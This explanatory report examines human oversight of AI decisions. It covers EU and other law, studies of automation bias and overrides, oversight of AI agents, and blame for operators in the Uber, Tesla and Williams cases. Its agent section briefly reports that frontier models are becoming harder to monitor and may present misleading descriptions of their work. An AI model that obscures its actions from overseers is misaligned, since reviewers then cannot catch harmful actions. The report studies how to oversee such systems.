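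The court did not say how often a company must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on that score. Suppose the recruiter agrees with 890 of the 900 recommendations, or about 99%. She may have approved them blindly, or she may have read every CV and the tool was usually right. A high rate of agreement is a good reason for an authority to investigate, but the authority would also need to know what she looked at and for how long.

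#### A proposed amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate package of changes to data law. Under the proposal, automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. In our example, the fact that staff could have read the CVs in 75 hours would no longer count against the employer, although applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

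EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

### When the AI Act's duties start

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July, and sets these dates:

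| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for Annex I systems, which are products or safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

Older tools that private employers use are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the duties start. The amendments clarify that a tool's age depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, not when a particular customer bought it. If the vendor launches its CV tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can sell the tool to new customers in 2029, and neither the vendor nor those customers will have to comply with Articles 14 and 26.

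This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline. The benefit may not last, because companies often update AI tools, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, whatever the tool's age.

For products in Annex I, the Commission may also limit the oversight duties where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

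Companies still lack detailed guidance on what effective oversight involves. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but the Commission wrote in its May 2026 draft on classification that these would come later. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

European standards bodies are also writing a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which AESIA described in December 2025 as still under development. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU officially publishes a reference to it, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standard may therefore affect what providers build more than the wording of Article 14 does.

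### How other jurisdictions define human involvement

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that having this oversight does not remove a system from the high-risk category. Several other laws work more like Article 22 of the GDPR and apply fully only if human involvement is missing or too weak. Under those laws, a company can avoid some duties by adding a reviewer, so the legal definition of the reviewer's role matters a great deal.

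**The United Kingdom** replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK is now more permissive than the EU, because employers may generally make solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data. They must inform applicants and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

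**California** has the most precise definition. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, although businesses have until January 2027 to comply with these particular rules. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- analyse the output and any other relevant information;
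- have the authority to make or change the decision.

A recruiter who saw only the score would not meet the second requirement. California's separate rules on employment discrimination also cover software that merely helps a human decide, so adding a capable reviewer does not protect an employer from a discrimination claim.

**Colorado's** privacy rules, in force since 2023, recognise a category between full automation and real human involvement, in which a human only reviews the automated processing. A human is really involved only if they meaningfully consider the data or the output and have the authority to change or influence the result. People can opt out of important automated decisions that a human only reviews, but a company may refuse the request if a human is really involved. These rules do not protect job applicants. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never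 taken effect, with a law that starts in January 2027 and provides for human review of some adverse decisions.

**South Korea** has two relevant laws. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, including in recruitment. But officials have indicated that a system may fall outside this category if a human makes the final decision, which is the reverse of the EU's approach. Its privacy law separately lets people refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. The privacy regulator says, for example, that a hiring decision is not fully automated if a personnel committee considers an AI system's results and then really decides whom to hire.

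The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is more general. It requires states to adopt suitable oversight requirements and to provide effective procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects human rights. Its explanatory report suggests human review before or after a decision, by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This wording closely resembles that of the AI Act. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and they have some choice in how they apply it to private companies. A state could therefore comply without specifying how closely a recruiter at a private company must look at a CV.

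## Does human oversight catch errors and protect rights?

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to make 1,000 decisions, and 50 of them are wrong. An official who reviews them all catches 40% of the errors, which is 20, but also reverses 5% of the 950 correct decisions, which is about 48. Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to about 78, counting the 30 she missed and the 48 she introduced.

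### The break-even point

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the official corrects more decisions than she spoils. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses. For each decision the system makes, she corrects *c* × *e* on average and spoils *f* × (1 − *e*). She therefore does more good than harm if

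*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1%, and her rate of 5% is more than twice that. The rule also means that more than half of her reversals have to be right, but only 20 of the 68 are.

The better the system, the harder this becomes. Here is the same official with four different systems:

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Highest false-reversal rate at which review still helps |
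|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 78 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 56 | 0.4% |

The human reviewer is useful only if the system is wrong more than about 11% of the time. With the best system, she increases the number of errors more than fivefold.

The table assumes that she behaves the same way whatever the system, but people who rarely see a mistake become worse at spotting one. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Similarly, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. The result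 suggests that a good tool makes its overseer less attentive, though an employer could hardly justify buying a worse one on purpose.

An official who expects few mistakes may also reverse fewer decisions. If she approves everything, she adds no errors but leaves the agency's original 50 in place, so her review doesn't protect the people they affect.

Some errors are also more serious than others. Wrongly refusing a family benefits may be much worse than wrongly paying them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise, to people who check AI output. They should be more willing to change the output when errors are common or harmful to miss, and less willing when false alarms are harmful. In our example, the official does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are on average at least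 2.4 times as serious as the ones she introduces.

If a recruiter wrongly reinstates an applicant rejected by a CV-screening tool, the employer wastes an interview. If the recruiter misses a wrongful rejection, the applicant may miss out on a job. This difference favours reviewing only rejections. But if the employer has a fixed number of interview slots, the reinstated applicant takes somebody else's place, and the harms of the two mistakes become more alike.

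In discrimination cases, people may disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a provider that tests its hiring tool against one statistical measure of fairness. The person who oversees the tool for the employer has to follow EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. If she departs from the tool's ranking, the provider may count that as a mistake even when a court would consider it a correction.

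### Early doubts and later evidence

In 2022, the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

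Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, which fits the break-even rule. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, which matter most for oversight.

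Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so few of them involved modern language models. Trials with doctors have since produced a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2024 in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In trials from 2025 and 2026, AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI were not reliably better than AI alone. A 2026 meta-analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that the benefits of working with language models depend on the task and remain very uncertain.

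The evidence that AI can improve human decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that humans can improve AI decisions. That may be enough for a hospital that wants better diagnoses, but a law that relies on human oversight needs evidence that humans can improve on the AI's decisions.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

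In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played job and loan applicants in an experiment. They solved as many addition problems as they could in five minutes to simulate doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to give back. The researchers used the results to train models that predict how an applicant will perform. A "fair" version excluded gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

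That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 saw grades from the fair version and 477 saw grades from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. With the fair AI, German professionals still preferred Germans and Italian professionals still preferred Italians.

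The professionals did not trust the AI very much. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, not much better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Although the professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice, their choices still reflected its bias. A slight influence is enough to have this effect if it pushes thousands of choices in the same direction.

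The experiment was artificial because the "applicants" were short profiles with six characteristics, and nobody read a CV or met a candidate. The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they represented their employer's perspective, were not willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends providing that guidance, giving professionals data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the decisions that people and AI produce together.

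In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, people who used a racially biased AI tool often followed its recommendations. HCAMag's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* quotes the researchers as saying that "participants mirrored the AI". The two experiments found different levels of deference to AI, but in both, human reviewers failed to stop the bias.

### Doctors with a mistaken adviser

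Hiring decisions have no definitive correct answers, so much of the best evidence on whether people catch errors comes from medicine, where researchers can insert a mistake and see who notices it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

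Training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

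Doctors can also fail to learn from experience that an AI system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which a system wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Both groups responded equally, but the doctors struggled to learn this from treating a series of patients and seeing the results.

These results may exaggerate how often professionals defer to AI at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies with strong automation bias used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found a much weaker effect or none.

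A recent experiment with pathologists supports this, up to a point. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they move their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI, but 38 of those changes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. The 560 include assessments for which the AI was right, so the pathologists must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice.

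Most of these experiments measure only how many errors people catch, but the break-even rule also requires knowing how often people reverse correct decisions. The experiments present participants with far more errors than a good system would make, which may keep them unusually alert.

### When people overrule the machine

Evidence on overrides fills part of this gap. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI diagnosis. They disagreed with it at first in 499 of 1,300 assessments and accepted it in 395 of these. They were right in 96% of the cases where they gave way and in 32% of the cases where they held out:

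| Clinicians | Times they rejected the AI's diagnosis | Times they were right to |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 48 | 8 (17%) |

No group was right in more than half of its overrides. This doesn't quite prove that the overrides did harm, because an ear can have several diseases and the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong. But the junior residents, at least, could do little to improve on this AI system's diagnoses. All the groups benefited from AI support, which corrected 384 initial errors in total and turned only 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

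In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied real decisions by American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

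A court could therefore benefit from oversight if it knew which judges belonged to that 10%. To identify them, it would have to track the results of each judge's overrides, which is difficult for bail because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have reoffended. A company would have the same problem with rejected job applicants.

People sometimes override AI tools correctly. Riccardo Fogliato, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova studied workers at a child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had made a tool display some wrong risk scores. According to the abstract that Talking Machines reproduces, the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. This was probably because they had other information about the family, whereas the ear clinicians were looking at the same image as the AI.

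### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an overseer has to meet:

- **causal power**, meaning that she can actually change the outcome;
- **access to information** about the system, its output and the situation;
- **self-control**, meaning that she can decide what to do and carry it out, which fatigue or stress may prevent;
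- **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to prevent the harms that she has to watch for.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could choose either applicant, and the interface showed them how each characteristic affected the AI's grade. Their intentions were the problem, because some shared the AI's prejudices and those interviewed put their employer's interests first. The hotline workers, however, seem to have had the information and the will to correct the tool.

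Overseers may also be less willing to override a system if they will suffer for a failed override but not for a failed approval. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright attributes this increase to judges having less to fear from a bad outcome when they follow a recommendation.

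Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways it can work, each harder than the one before. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to notice which outputs are bad. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An agency that cannot achieve synergy may still benefit from a reliable handover, for example if the system refers every application with missing documents to an official.

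They also recommend oversight at several levels. One person might check individual cases while another looks for patterns over weeks or months. Only the second person could have seen the generic AI's bias against women and Italians, because no single choice between two applicants would have revealed it.

### Which remedies work?

**Explanations** are the most popular remedy, but their record is disappointing. *From model failure to system harm* also reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a deliberately biased AI system reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Visual explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions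 and can strengthen misplaced trust.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its answer was easier than solving the task from scratch. For example, a recruiter can quickly check a CV tool's claim that an applicant has no forklift licence, but a rejection for "weak leadership potential" gives the recruiter nothing to check.

**Deciding before seeing the AI's advice** also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It forces people to form their own opinion, but it takes away much of the time that AI is supposed to save. Some over-reliance also remains, since the pathologists recorded their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

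A variation is to show people two possible answers instead of one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the model had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it had got wrong, where human judgement was needed.

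**Workload limits** are plausibly useful, but the evidence for them is less direct. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews identify mental overload as the main reason people fail to verify a machine's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions for overseers. These sources do not establish how many cases a person can properly review in a day, which must depend on the work.

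**Seeded errors**, like the deliberate mistakes in AESIA's "forced error" mode, can keep people alert by making errors less rare. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 participants learned to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but not always thoroughly enough.

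An agency can also measure whether oversight works by inserting errors on purpose and counting how many the official catches. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that outsiders can't tell from a system's output whether anyone was able to override it, so they can verify only that a company appointed and trained somebody. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the problem, but the point is right. If the agency inserts 20 errors and the official catches eight, her catch rate is 40%, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. With 100 errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to roughly 30–50%. The agency must remove every inserted error before it affects anyone, and it still needs to check a sample of the official's reversals to learn how many are wrong.

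**Warnings about particular answers** have produced one of the more encouraging results. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

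The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments. This is a sensible way to direct a doctor's attention, but the doctors still relied on AI to know when to distrust AI. If all the models make the same mistake, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong answer.

### Overseeing AI agents

A person usually cannot review every step an AI agent takes. Suppose an insurer's agents take 100,000 actions a day. Checking each action for ten seconds would take 278 hours a day and require about 35 full-time reviewers, and ten seconds may not be enough to understand what an agent is doing.

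Companies have so far dealt with this partly by limiting how much agents do before a person steps in. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. These limits will be hard to keep as agents become able to work for hours without help, because an agent that stops every ten steps saves its user much less time.

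In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she reviews the agent's behaviour only once a month, it may have revealed a colleague's unpublished results before she checks. They propose that she set rules in advance, have the agent consult her during the work only in situations the rules specify, and then inspect its records and improve the rules.

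Referring only some actions to a person makes the amount of review manageable, but how much it protects people depends on the rules for choosing those actions. Suppose the insurer's agents refer 1% of their actions. At a minute each, the day's 1,000 reviews take about 17 hours, which two or three people could manage. Suppose also that 100 of the day's actions are harmful, the rules refer 60 of them, and the reviewers recognise 40% of those. The reviewers would then stop 24 harmful actions and the other 76 would go ahead, including 40 that even better reviewers could not have stopped because the rules did not refer them.

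Two agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision, which a company would miss if it compared them only by accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

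Reviewers also need to know what an agent is doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This threatens the access to information that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. More training or time will not help a reviewer who sees a misleading description of the agent's work. When agents are hard to monitor, limiting what they can access, for example by giving them an account that cannot make payments above €500, is safer than relying on someone to notice a bad payment.

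### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Some defenders of human oversight would say that error counts leave out much of its purpose. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, relates oversight to a broad idea of fairness that includes accountability and empathy. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, although they do not think it cures AI's risks. On this view, a woman who loses her benefits is entitled to have a person consider her situation, even if a machine would be right slightly more often.

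This is a serious argument. Few people would want a computer to convict them of a crime, however accurate it was. But the argument supports oversight only when somebody considers the case. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that deferring to a machine is morally troubling because it interferes with the overseer's duty to exercise human judgement. An official who approves 900 decisions without reading them shows no respect to the people concerned. She may also take the blame for decisions she could not properly check.

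Human reviewers may not judge each case on its merits. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they did this better than AI, but in the experiment, professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. Applicants judged by a prejudiced person are not obviously treated with more dignity than those judged by a prejudiced machine.

The argument from contestability is stronger. Someone who thinks a decision is wrong needs a person who will listen, consider new evidence and change the result if necessary. Hearing appeals can also reduce errors, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. Suppose 100 people challenge the agency's decisions and 30 of those decisions were wrong. The official from our first example, with the same catch rate of 40% and false-reversal rate of 5%, now corrects 12 errors and introduces three or four, so the total falls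 from 30 to about 22. She now reduces errors as long as her false-reversal rate is below about 17%, compared with 2.1% when she reviewed everybody.

Appeals miss people who do not know that anything went wrong, or who lack the time or confidence to complain. Somebody still has to look for patterns in decisions nobody challenges.

Teodorescu and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. Whether that trust is a benefit depends on what the human does. If the agency told the woman that an official had spent 30 seconds on her case and almost never disagreed with the computer's output, she would probably find the process less legitimate, and the agency would not deserve any trust it kept by hiding those facts.

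Even genuine human consideration may leave other claimants worse off. In the first example, review left 28 more people with wrong decisions than the system alone would have. The agency would have to explain to them why showing respect to everyone justified their loss. It could avoid most of that harm if, instead of having an official glance at every file, it offered a proper hearing to anyone who asks, with an official who has the time and power to change the result.

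## Who is blamed when the human overseer fails?

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly cuts off a disabled man's payments, and an official approved the decision after a 30-second review. She is easy to blame because her name is on the file. It is much harder to find out who designed the screen she used or who decided how many cases she had to finish that day.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this official's position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who has formal authority over a system but little practical control takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

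### How a crumple zone forms

One of Elish's examples is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots in control. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes. To recover from a stall, they needed to lower the nose, but one of them kept raising it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, which made the correct action seem like a mistake.

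French investigators criticised the plane's feedback and the crew's training as well as the pilots' responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already started replacing the sensors on this model, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Technicians operated it, but the manufacturer got the blame. The comparison suggests four conditions that produce a crumple zone:

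- **The technology works as designed.** The Therac-25 had a software error that investigators could prove. The Air France autopilot did what its certificate required, which was to give the pilots time to take over. The certificate did not cover how well people cope with a sudden handover, so only the pilots appeared to have failed.
- **The operator can see that something is wrong but is badly placed to fix it.** The Therac-25 told technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so nobody could expect them to intervene. The pilots had plenty of alarms.
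- **The public looks for an explanation before investigators have one.** The Therac-25 accidents became widely known only after months of inquiries.
- **A rule already makes the operator responsible.** US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even if a computer does most of the flying.

Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. An operator who made real mistakes, as the Air France pilots did, can still take more of the blame than her share of control justifies.

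### Uber's test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic brakes that would probably have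 stopped it in time, as Elish notes, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was controlling the car.

| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation | A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability |
| Civil claims | No reported damages award | Settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms |
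| The safety board's findings | Her failure to watch the road was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and weak measures against complacency contributed |

The car's brakes worked, and the safety board thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had chosen the software and the delay, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier. People become less attentive when they seldom have to intervene, so Uber could have expected a lone driver's attention to lapse. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had the least influence over those choices. Tempe's police chief had suggested within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, two months before the first federal report described the software's failures.

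### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami divided the blame for another crash more evenly. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

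McGee had far more control than the Air France pilots. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit and would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. He also accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs.

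But the order also describes a system that did little to keep him attentive. In three months, McGee received 23 "strikeouts", which interrupted his use of Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his access. Its manual said that drivers should use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a country road. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but did not warn him or brake.

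Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash, as Fortune (2025) reported. McGee had already settled a separate lawsuit with the plaintiffs. In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%:

| | Total damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million | $200 million |
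| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

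Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

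The plaintiffs had argued that the car also needed software limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these safeguards were not standard in 2019, and that punishing Tesla for leaving them out would discourage companies from adding safety features at all. It also warns that the extra braking could make a car stop for a hazard that isn't there and cause a collision from behind. This objection to the braking system is reasonable, but the brief is less convincing against limits on where Autopilot works, because Tesla's own manual already told drivers where not to use its automatic steering.

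McGee deserved much of the blame, so he was not merely a crumple zone. But the jury did not accept that a human overseer's carelessness frees the designer of all responsibility. The result might have been very different if McGee himself had been injured. Marquette University Law School points out that in most US states, an injured driver who was 67% at fault would receive nothing from Tesla.

The division of fault would also matter less to victims in the EU, where the new Product Liability Directive would let a bystander injured by a defective car claim full compensation from the manufacturer. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

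### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. He was innocent, but they held him for about 30 hours.

Michigan's state police had run a blurred image from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which produced a ranked list of possible matches. An old driving licence photo of Williams was ninth. An examiner chose it and sent Detroit police a report with a warning that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant.

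At least four people could have stopped the arrest, but each relied on an earlier step. The software had searched for people who looked like the man in the video, and the contractor was then asked to pick out someone who looked like him, so the line-up was not independent evidence. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

In 2021 Williams sued the city, Craig and the detective. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 plus legal fees. The settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows such a result without other evidence. It also requires training on the technology's risks and a review of cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce these terms for four years.

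Williams did not sue DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software, or the companies that made its algorithms, so they did not have to explain in court why an innocent man was on the list or how the display affected the examiner's choice. Unlike Vasquez, the detective had plenty of time and real authority, so he doesn't fit Elish's description well. The city paid for its own failure, but if Williams had sued DataWorks Plus, the warning on the report would have given the company a ready defence.

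### Can an oversight duty become a liability shield?

Critics of human oversight fear that the law could make this defence routine. The recruiter with one day to review 900 rejections recommended by a CV-screening tool might approve them all, although the vendor's instructions require a proper check of each one. If an applicant complains, the vendor can point to its instructions, the employer can blame the recruiter, and the recruiter can say that she had 32 seconds per CV and relied on the score.

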